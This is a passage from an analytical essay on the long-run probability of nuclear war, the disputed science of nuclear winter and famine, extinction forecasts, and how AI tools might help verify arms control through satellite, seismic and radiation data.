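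I would not lean hard on the exact percentages, a careful statistician might add, because they depend on where the calculation starts.

If every rate is equally likely at the outset, as the French mathematician Laplace assumed in a similar problem, the chance of war is 55% in a century and 93% in a millennium. The calculation ignores near misses and everything else people know about how wars start.

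Ord also points out that long survival is less reassuring if the true rate cannot be close to zero. Perhaps no world with several nuclear-armed rivals can get the risk below 0.05% a year, however well they behave. If so, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is at most 61%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 is under 1%. Even without such a minimum, a constant risk of unknown size eventually leads to war, but it takes longer, with a 91% chance of war within 10,000 years.

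The argument from survival is much stronger for older dangers. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord says that humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, so the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids should be below about 1 in 1,000 per century. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than one century, so humanity's survival through the other 1,999 is no evidence about the risk they pose.

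### If the risk keeps falling

A constant yearly risk of 0.5% would make war almost certain over a thousand years. If the risk halved every 50 years, the total chance of war over all future time would be about 30%, and the chance in the first century alone would be 24%. The total would rise to about 50% if the risk halved every 100 years, and to about 75% if it halved every 200 years.

The chance that a war ever happens depends on *S*, the sum of the yearly risks over all future years. When each yearly risk is small, that chance is close to 1 − e^(−*S*). War is certain eventually if *S* is infinite, but if *S* is finite there is some chance that it never happens. That chance is better than even only if *S* is below about 0.7. In the example where the yearly risk halves every 50 years, *S* is about 0.36.

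A risk can keep falling towards zero and still fail this test. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5% now, half of that after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on. The risk falls so slowly that the yearly risks add up without limit, so war is certain eventually. The estimated risk in the gamma calculation above declines in the same way, which is why uncertainty delays war but does not rule it out.

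*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) gives an early version of this argument, using a model with a starting probability and a yearly reduction factor. If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 100%, however high the risk was at the start. If the risk doesn't fall, or if the proportion itself shrinks at a constant rate, the eventual probability is 100%. Suppose the risk starts at 0.5% a year and falls by 1.4% of its value in the first year, but each later percentage cut is 1% smaller than the one before. The risk then levels off at about 0.12% a year instead of falling towards zero, so the eventual probability of war is still 100%.

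This is a demanding standard for politics. A treaty that cuts the risk once and then stays in force does not meet it, because the remaining risk still adds up over time. Ord uses *existential security* for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* takes this to mean that the total risk across all time stays low, which requires the risk per century to keep falling. The essay suggests this might happen without ever greater effort, because some protective measures keep working in later centuries and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to discover. For war, running out of new technologies would help only with new weapons, because the old ones would still exist.

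Few people need a guarantee for all time, though. A government that cared about the next 500 years could accept a constant risk of 0.01% a year, which adds up to about 5% over that period.

### If the risk rises or comes in bursts

There are also good reasons to think the risk may be rising. Bunn points to growing hostility between the United States and both of its main rivals, and to technologies such as anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks, for which nobody has agreed what counts as escalation. He also guesses that the recent wars have made Iran more likely to have nuclear weapons in ten years, because it now has more reason to want a deterrent.

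The number of potential nuclear conflicts grows faster than the number of nuclear states. Nine states make 36 pairs, and twelve would make 66. Counting pairs exaggerates the effect, because most pairs, like Britain and France, are harmless, but states rarely build nuclear weapons without an enemy in mind. The number of nuclear states can also fall. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory a few years later.

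Even slow growth in a yearly risk has a large effect over centuries. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which a growing number of people or groups could use a technology that ends civilisation. If a constant number would give civilisation an even chance of lasting 600 years, growth of 1% a year in that number cuts this to about 190 years. The same arithmetic applies to war. A yearly risk of 0.25% gives a 39% chance of war over 200 years if it stays constant. If it grows by 1% a year, it reaches 1.8% by the end of that period, and the chance of war over the 200 years rises to about 80%.

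Past peace is a poor guide to the future if the risk of war grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage each year. Ord finds that having survived a risk of unknown size is still reassuring if the risk grows in proportion to time, or to some power of time, but not if it grows exponentially. The risk of death grows like this with age, so a man of ninety can expect fewer remaining years than a man of forty, even though he has already survived much longer.

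The first table still holds if some years are much more dangerous than others, as long as the dangerous years are scattered at random. Suppose the risk of war is 0.05% in most years but 5% in a crisis year, and one year in 25, chosen at random, is a crisis year. The average risk is then about 0.25% a year, and the chance of war over a century is 22%, the same as if every year had been equally dangerous.

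Swings in the yearly risk make its average hard to estimate. Hellman's examples from after the Cold War include two incidents that didn't become major crises. In Kosovo in 1999, the British general Mike Jackson refused an order from his American superior that risked a clash with Russian troops, telling him, "Sir, I'm not going to start World War Three for you." In 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian jet near the Syrian border. If very dangerous decades come about once a century, there is a 44% chance that none will begin in a given 81-year period, and people who lived through such a period would be far too optimistic about the risk.

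Dangerous years may also come in long runs, such as a cold war that lasts for decades. If the long-run average risk is the same, this clustering makes at least one war somewhat less likely over a fixed period, because more of the danger falls in the same few decades. It also means that safety can be temporary. Ord describes a model, suggested by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's robustness rises and falls at random and the thing ends if its robustness falls too low. Long survival is evidence that robustness is currently high, but the next change is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

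### The "time of perils"

Some people think the present danger is a phase that humanity will either outgrow or fail to survive. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that on many planets a species discovers science, quickly gains the power to destroy itself, and then either sets limits on its own actions and passes safely through "the time of perils", or perishes. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries.

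In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom, and that this cannot continue. He expects that within a few centuries people will either bring the risks under control or, very likely, lose their long-term future. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. That figure includes nuclear war, but he thinks engineered diseases and AI are larger dangers.

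The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe we live in a temporary "time of perils" have given little reason to expect the danger to end. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% per century, and somebody can cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the risk returns to 20% in every later century, the cut is worth a tenth of one century of human life, because a later catastrophe will probably destroy what the cut saved. If the peril lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. If the peril lasts twenty centuries before the drop, the cut is worth 0.4 centuries. So the cut is worth many centuries only if the peril is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of death each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, they should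 do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

He then examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall. One is growing wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, and Thorstad replies that nobody has explained why this should happen or how it would reduce risk so much. He estimates that a country with 5% of the world's population that began to care about everybody would have twenty times as many people to protect, so unity could make survival at most about twenty times as important to it. This seems to miss how unity would prevent war. Russia and the United States already have ample reason to avoid a nuclear war because they would lose so much in one, but they don't trust each other. If countries stopped seeing each other as enemies, much of the danger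 would disappear even if they cared no more about the rest of humanity than they do now.

Another argument, from economics, is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. He proposed in 2020 that societies become dangerous before they become rich enough to spend much on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so the risk rises at first and then falls. But in his model, a catastrophe may be unavoidable if the risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the main dangers come more from new technology than from consumption. He adds that safety research can itself create dangers, and that countries will spend too little on safety that everyone shares.

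The economic argument is weaker still for war between rivals. In the model, spending on safety makes the world safer, but when a government that feels threatened spends on missiles, its rival feels less safe and does the same. Greater wealth could pay for better inspections or for larger arsenals, as it has in China.

Stopping technological progress today would not remove the danger, because the world would still have 12,000 nuclear warheads. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that stopping is safe only if no risky technology exists yet. If one does, further progress can reduce the total risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to pay for them.

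Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to settle other planets to stay alive. Thorstad replies that settlements protect mainly against natural disasters, and Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from those at only one in 10,000 over the next century. A self-sufficient colony on Mars might keep the species going after a nuclear war, though it would offer less protection against a hostile superintelligence. But it would not make a war on Earth less likely, and the colonies might fight one another.

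Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the peril by putting civilisation under a single authority. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, takes that possibility seriously and gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. It also argues that assuming a constant risk leads to absurd conclusions. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which would leave humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The reply is right that nobody should be so sure that the yearly risk is constant. But part of its argument relies on one-off dangers, which Bostrom calls step risks, and it accepts that nuclear war is a state risk.

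### What would have to bring the risk of war down

Thorstad's two conditions can be expressed in terms of the yearly risk of war. Suppose that risk stays at 0.25% for some time and then falls permanently to a new level. The table gives the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 1,000 years.

| Years before the risk falls | Falls to 0.1% | Falls to 0.01% | Falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
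| 50 | 66% | 20% | 13% |
| 100 | 68% | 29% | 23% |
| 300 | 77% | 56% | 53% |

A modest cut in the yearly risk achieves little over centuries, even if it comes soon. Cutting the risk to 0.01% a year makes a great difference, and after that, reaching that level sooner matters more than cutting the risk further.

Cutting the yearly risk from 0.25% to 0.01% means dividing it by 25, so any route to war that now accounts for more than 4% of the risk would have to become rarer. Perfect warning systems would not be enough, because governments could still choose to escalate. Friendship among the United States, China and Russia would not be enough either, unless they also used their influence to settle the disputes in Korea and South Asia. Conflicts among the three make up about a third of the risk in the 2024 survey, and removing them would leave about 0.17% a year, or an 81% chance of war over a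 millennium.

Persbo argues that only removing all nuclear weapons, with safeguards against their return, would eliminate the risk. Disarmament would end false alarms about missiles, at least while it lasted. But people would still know how to build the weapons, and in a serious crisis each side might race to rebuild them first.

Whatever lowers the risk also has to last. Suppose a peace with no risk broke down once every 500 years on average, and each time the world spent 50 years at today's risk of 0.25% a year before restoring it. The long-run risk would then average about 0.02% a year, twice the level in the table's middle column. Few political arrangements have survived for 500 years, and hardly any of those had to keep rival armed states at peace.

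## Could a nuclear war end civilisation or the human species?

A nuclear war could range from one weapon fired at a military base to thousands exploding over cities. In the mildest case, a state uses one or a few weapons and the fighting stops. A larger war might kill tens of millions of people, mostly in the countries fighting it. A war that fills the upper atmosphere with smoke could cause famine everywhere, including in countries that took no part. The worst outcome would be an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

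The median forecasts for these outcomes differ widely. In the table, the figures for 10 million deaths come from the 2024 expert survey, and the others come from the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them. All are converted to constant yearly rates.

| Event | Nuclear specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.6% | 0.5% |
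| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| They kill more than a tenth of humanity | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| They leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.007% | 0.001% |

Only four specialists answered the question about 1,000 deaths, and about a dozen answered the tournament's other two questions, so their figures are rough. A nuclear war would almost certainly have to cause a famine to kill a tenth of humanity, because even very large attacks on cities would probably kill less than 5% of humanity directly.

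Knowing one of these risks is not enough to work out the others. Suppose one world has a 1% yearly chance of nuclear use, but only one case in 1,000 grows into a war that causes global famine. Another world has a 0.1% yearly chance of nuclear use, but half of the cases grow that large. The second world has a tenth of the risk of nuclear use but fifty times the risk of such a famine.

Scouras points out that deterrence may depend on the fear that any nuclear use could escalate to a holocaust. If so, cutting arsenals would make the worst war less deadly but might make a nuclear war of some size more likely. He also thinks any study of global catastrophe should include small nuclear wars, because they make large ones more likely.

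### From burning cities to failed harvests

Most of the deaths in the worst forecasts come from nuclear winter, a long cooling caused by smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, covers the process from the first fires to the effects on the food supply.

A nuclear explosion gives off enough heat to start fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows may blow out the flames or leave smouldering rubble that starts new ones. Where there is plenty to burn and little wind, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which one huge column of hot air rises and draws in air from every side. A firestorm formed at Hiroshima but not at Nagasaki.

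The smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight, and its effect on the climate depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and snow remove most soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins at roughly 12 km over much of the world, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the soot, and the warmed air carries it higher. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019–20 rose in this way and travelled around the world for months. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, whereas climate scientists usually assume at least 5 million tonnes when they model a nuclear war.

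Once the soot has spread, less sunlight reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and oceans more slowly, and rainfall declines. The smoke also damages the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light gets through. Crops get less light and a shorter growing season, and in northern countries frost may kill them in summer.

### How many people might starve?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues, including Alan Robock and Brian Toon, two leading nuclear winter researchers. The study covers six hypothetical wars, five between India and Pakistan and one among the United States, its allies, Russia and China. Xia called the results "really bad" in Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*.

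Each simulated war lasts a week in May. A climate model calculates how the soot changes temperature, rain and sunlight, and models of crops and fisheries calculate how those changes affect the supply of calories. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gives as many people as it can about 1,900 calories a day, while everyone else starves by the end of the second year.

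| War | Weapons on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
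| Great powers and allies | 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

A nuclear war that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere would cut the calories from the main crops by about 7% for five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, they would fall by about 90%. The largest war would starve four in five people, based on the 2010 population of 6.7 billion in the countries studied.

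The larger wars in the table look too large for today's arsenals. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, fewer than the 500 in the table, and most are probably much smaller than 100 kilotons. The 4,400 weapons in the last row outnumber all the warheads now deployed in the world. The largest scenario suggested by the National Academies has 2,000, assuming that states would use about half of their stockpiles and keep the rest in reserve. However, India and Pakistan have more than enough warheads for the war with 100 small weapons, which would still put a quarter of a billion people at risk of starvation, most of them outside both countries.

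The death tolls also depend heavily on what people do. Xia and colleagues calculate that even with 47 million tonnes of soot there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. The same failed harvests could therefore lead to 2.5 billion deaths or, in principle, to hardly any. The second outcome can't be relied on, because more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though the world had plenty of food.

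The estimates also leave out fallout, disease, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which makes them too low. In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, Nick Ritchie argues that even a "limited" exchange could bring down food, water, power and financial systems far from any explosion. This is plausible, but such collapses are much harder to model than the weather, and no one has estimated how many people they would kill.

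### The dispute over soot

Reisner and colleagues (2018), who work mainly at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, reached a very different answer for the smallest of these wars in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 km, their climate model produced about the same cooling as earlier studies had. But when they simulated the fires too, the fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and nearly all of it stayed below 12 km, where the weather soon removed it. None of their simulations that used this result produced a nuclear winter.

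The two groups therefore largely agree about what soot in the stratosphere would do. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to the amount of soot and the type of fire.

Robock's group objected mainly that Reisner's team had put too little fuel in the simulated city, which resembled a suburb, and had made the wind too strong for a firestorm. They also objected that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes and left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into cloud, which would push the smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues answered that their wind, at 2.4 metres per second, was gentle enough for a firestorm. Their new simulations, with more fuel, did not loft much more soot. They accepted that condensation needed more work, which is a significant concession because the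 dispute is about whether smoke climbs the last few kilometres.

Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, produced a third study of the same war, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, which connects a model of individual fire plumes to a model of the global climate. According to *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, an online discussion of this research, the Livermore team took no position on how likely firestorms are, but found that if firestorms formed, there was a significant chance that soot would reach the stratosphere.

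Some of the argument is about motives. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have generally found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He thinks the weapons laboratories' interest in a credible nuclear threat has shaped their judgment. Some tournament forecasters instead suspected the nuclear winter researchers of bias, because many of them have campaigned for arms control. Both suspicions are reasonable, but they don't help determine how high the smoke would rise.

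A nuclear war might cause a terrible famine even if the soot estimates are far too high. If only a tenth of the 150 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, that would be close to the amount that starves over 900 million people in Xia's model. If only a hundredth did, the cooling would be milder than in any of the six modelled wars. Reisner's team studied only a hundred weapons of 15 kilotons, so their result doesn't show which fraction is more realistic for a war between great powers.

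### What the official reviews have found

The National Academies concluded that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well, but know much less about how modern cities burn and how societies would react. The uncertainty grows with each step from explosion to famine. They also noted that a plausible war today would involve far fewer warheads than the wars scientists studied in the 1980s. They did no modelling of their own and did not choose between the two groups, but recommended that researchers run several models on the same scenarios to find out where their results differ.

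That has not happened on any scale. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the outline of an October lecture at Stanford, Toon complains that no federal agency has set up a research programme. He says nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, which would be a fairly cheap way to narrow the dispute.

The United Nations is conducting its first study since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war. A panel of 21 experts will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Their remit includes radiation, which the National Academies left out. The chair, Ana María Cetto, briefed diplomats on the panel's progress in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025), but the panel has not released any conclusions. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from the international scientists'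 organisation Pugwash, still described the work as under way in November.

Existing models do not support the claim that nuclear war would wipe out humanity. The panel's deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at its first meeting in September 2025 that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times.

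### Why the estimates for extinction are so low

The tournament's nuclear specialists gave a median chance of 0.55% that nuclear weapons would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.074%. Ord's estimate is 0.1% over about a century, which also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation. Other estimates that the Forecasting Research Institute collected run from 0.005% to 1.6%, so the highest is about 300 times the lowest.

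Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for a global catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often forecasters think such a catastrophe would end in extinction. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and their forecasts imply that about one such catastrophe in 54 would cause extinction. Specialists gave an 8% chance, and their forecasts imply about one in 15. The specialists' forecast was twice as high as the superforecasters' for the catastrophe but seven times as high for extinction, probably because the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about war.

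The figures are low mainly because people live nearly everywhere. In the largest of Xia's wars, about 1.4 billion people still have enough to eat. The tournament would count the result as extinction only if fewer than one in 270,000 of them survived whatever came next. Forecasters noted that most targets are in the northern hemisphere, and that nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. Australia's wheat does fairly well in Xia's model even with 150 million tonnes of soot. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself after losing all foreign trade. People elsewhere might turn to foods that need little sunlight or warmth, though *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* cautions that this depends on how much industry, energy and trade survive.

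Scouras goes further and sees no credible way for nuclear war to kill everyone. He points to earlier fears. In 1942, physicists considered whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. In the 1950s many people expected fallout to poison the whole planet, and in the 1970s the main worry became the loss of the ozone layer. Scientists later found both dangers to be more limited. This record is a good reason to be sceptical of the next extinction theory, but it doesn't justify certainty. Fallout largely surprised the bomb's designers, and there may be other effects nobody has thought of. Toon says deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach the planet's population.

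A collapse that people never recovered from would be an existential catastrophe too. Survivors would have seeds, books and plenty of scrap metal, but much of the easily extracted coal and oil would already be gone. Nobody has good evidence on how likely they would be to rebuild.

Civilisation is much easier to destroy than the species, at least within one country. Scouras doubts that the United States would remain a constitutional republic after even a fairly limited nuclear attack. He thinks a large war could set civilisation back by centuries.

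### Why later centuries could be worse

All these estimates assume a world something like the present one. If the yearly rates stayed constant, the risk of extinction over 1,000 years would be about 1% by the superforecasters' figures and 7% by the specialists', far below the corresponding risk of a nuclear war. But the tournament's forecasters did not expect constant rates. The superforecasters' medians imply a yearly risk of extinction about ten times as high between 2050 and 2100 as before 2030, and the specialists' imply a three- or fourfold increase. Both groups' figures for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity imply a slight fall in yearly risk. The numbers are tiny and the comparison is crude, but the forecasters seem to have thought that a future war could be deadlier even if it was no more likely.

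A future nuclear war could be worse than one today if a new arms race took the world back to the 70,000 warheads of the 1980s. The damage would not grow in proportion to the arsenals, because there are only so many large cities to burn, and the National Academies note that extra smoke makes less difference once the sky is already dark. But such a war could reach places that a war today would spare, including the southern countries where survivors would be most likely to find food.

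States may also use other weapons alongside nuclear ones. An engineered disease could spread to the islands and remote farms that no missile would target, and survivors weakened by hunger would have few doctors or drugs to treat it. A nuclear war and a pandemic together could be much more dangerous than either alone, since each would weaken protection against the other. None of the famine models includes this combination.

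Technology could also make people safer. If a country could grow most of its food indoors and its power stations survived the war, a few dark summers would be much less dangerous.

Over centuries there could also be more than one war. If the second came a few hundred years after the first, the survivors' descendants might have recovered, in which case the risk of extinction would be roughly the same as in the first war. A second war after only twenty years would strike a smaller population with empty grain stores, and the countries that had fed the survivors of the first might now be targets.

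## Could AI tools make arms control easier to negotiate and verify?

Smaller arsenals would make most of these wars less deadly, but a government that suspects its rival of hiding warheads has little reason to give up its own. To verify an agreement, inspectors have to count the weapons a state declares and find any hidden ones in time for their own government to respond. The host has to be able to allow this without revealing how its weapons work. These aims conflict, because the more closely inspectors examine a warhead, the more they learn about how to build or defeat one.

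*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes the compromise in the lapsed New START treaty, which allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors picked a missile, the hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the bumps. Russian inspectors still objected to a hard American cover because they thought it could conceal more than eight warheads.

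The treaty did not let inspectors enter the buildings where each side stored its spare warheads, and it did not limit short-range weapons, of which Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 and the United States about 200. Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that verification so far has counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and aircraft that carry them. A treaty that limited every warhead would need other methods.

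### Small cheating and large cheating

Suppose a state hides ten warheads, and its rival has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of missing all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the chance of finding at least one is 65%.

| Chance of finding each warhead | 1 hidden | 10 hidden | 50 hidden | 200 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
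| 30% | 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Large-scale cheating is therefore very risky even when inspectors are bad at finding any particular warhead, while a state that hides one or two will probably get away with it. How much that matters depends on how many weapons the treaty allows. Ten extra warheads would make almost no difference beside the 1,770 that the United States deploys, but if every other country had disarmed, they would make their owner the world's only nuclear power. A 65% chance of detection might be good enough for a treaty that leaves each side with 1,000 warheads, but nowhere near enough for the complete disarmament that Persbo wants.

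The calculation assumes that finding one warhead makes it no easier to find the others. A cheating state can break that assumption by putting all ten in one bunker. If the bunker has a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance of finding any warheads falls from 65% to 10%, although inspectors who found the bunker would find all ten. If the 10% chance recurs every year, inspectors have a 65% chance of finding the bunker within ten years. But their chance of finding it within the first two years, which may be all the time the state needs, is only 19%.

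AI could help verification most where the chance of finding hidden warheads is now low. If a tool raised the chance of finding each warhead from 1% to 10%, the chance of catching a country that hid ten would rise from 10% to 65%, though the other side would still have to decide how to respond.

### Watching from orbit

Satellites already make large construction projects very hard to hide, with or without AI. Digging one silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, private analysts using commercial satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months.

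AI is useful mainly because there are now far more images than people can examine. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but their images are hard to read by eye. Morić and Korda show an algorithm that finds aircraft in radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, and classifies them by type. They propose using such a program to monitor bomber bases and request a sharper photograph whenever the sky clears, so that inspectors can read a code painted on each bomber. Large aircraft parked on open concrete are about the easiest targets for such a program, and there seems to be no public trial of one against a country trying to fool it.

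The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, compares the radar signals that return from the same ground on successive satellite passes. The signals match closely if nothing has moved, but a truck that drives through between passes disturbs the surface enough to spoil the match. Inspectors can therefore detect activity that happened when no satellite was overhead. Morić and Korda propose using AI to search these comparisons for anything unusual around warhead stores. They also suggest covering the access roads with compacted sand, or laying chains across them, so that trucks leave clearer traces.

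The IAEA also collects more camera footage and sensor readings than its staff can easily review, and software is well suited to sorting them. But a program has very few known cases of diversion to learn from. It can learn what a normal week at a plant looks like and flag departures, but someone diverting material could change the routine slowly enough that each week looks normal.

Most ways to defeat satellite monitoring are simple. A state could put an inflatable missile in an empty silo. If it opened a missile's nose for a passing satellite, analysts could count the cones inside but not tell whether each held a nuclear warhead or a dummy. Under New START, the host country had an hour after an inspection was announced before it had to lock down the base, and Russia often used that hour to move mobile launchers out. Morić and Korda accept that current satellites would probably fail to detect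 a few warheads being moved.

States can also withhold the data that software would check. Morić and Korda think a refusal to explain something odd is a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors are likely to find on a visit. If so, AI might be most useful for generating more good questions, provided a treaty still requires states to answer them.

### Listening for small tests

A nuclear test shakes the ground, so seismometers can detect it from far away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, have not completed ratification. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs 307 monitoring facilities. According to a CTBTO statement (2026), the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around a thirtieth of the Hiroshima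 bomb.

In February 2026, American officials accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its main test site. Their public evidence was a seismic signal, equivalent to a magnitude 2.75 earthquake, recorded at a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. In Connecticut Public's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR says that the pattern of waves fits an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from only one station, so he thinks it could still have been natural. If it was a test, the explosion was probably equivalent to tens of tons of TNT, or to hundreds or even a thousand tons if China muffled it by setting it off in a large cavity.

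Nobody has been able to establish whether the alleged Chinese test took place. The CTBTO first said that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that day. Eleven days later it said that they had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, too small for it to judge the cause. The statements are compatible, but the change in emphasis did not help settle the question. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, notes that the coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing in the images to support or disprove the charge. China calls the charge a pretext for new American tests.

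Better software would help with signals like this. Eos, a geoscience magazine, reports on an AI method that combines readings from neighbouring seismometers and detects weak signals more reliably than older techniques. Using records of past explosions at a known site as templates may also make it possible to detect new ones there down to a few tons, according to a report cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Researchers in Australia and at Los Alamos used improved statistics rather than AI to raise the share of 140 known American tests that they classified correctly from 82% to 99%, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?*.

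These results come from Nevada, which has an unusually full record of explosions. So few have been recorded near North Korea's test site that Jemberie (2025), in *Machine-Learning Event Classification in North-East China Using Augmented Data*, had to start from a network trained for another purpose and add artificial examples. Earthquakes can also hide a test. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) reports that one detector's success rate in recognising a buried 1.7-ton explosion fell from 97% to 37% when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of it. A country that wanted to hide a test could wait for a swarm of small earthquakes.

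Even a very accurate program would mistake some earthquakes for secret tests. Suppose it correctly identifies 99% of earthquakes and 99% of explosions, and that a region has 2,000 small earthquakes and one secret test in a year. It will probably catch the test, but it will also flag about 20 earthquakes, so each alarm has only about a 5% chance of being real. Analysts can rule out most of the 20 with other evidence, but a government that already wants to accuse its rival might not wait for them to do so.

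The surest way to settle a dispute about a tiny nuclear test is to visit the site. Nuclear-armed states test small amounts of plutonium inside steel vessels, which afterwards contain radioactive debris. In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated the gamma rays that a detector outside the vessel would record in 66 million cases, varying the size of the explosion, the shielding and other factors an inspector would not know. They then trained a program on the ratios between lines in the spectrum. The program correctly classified explosions as above or below the equivalent of 1 kilogram of TNT more than 95% of the time, even when the true figure was within 100 grams of that threshold. Its estimates of the explosion's size were off by 12% on average for measurements taken between a month and a year after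 the test.

All 66 million cases were simulations, and the method requires on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Under the usual interpretation, whether the treaty bans a test depends on whether it produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but the program estimates only how much energy the test released. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that states might adopt a limit on energy instead, because inspectors could check it.

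### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors need to confirm that an object a state brings to be dismantled is really a warhead, but the state will not let them look inside. One answer is the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

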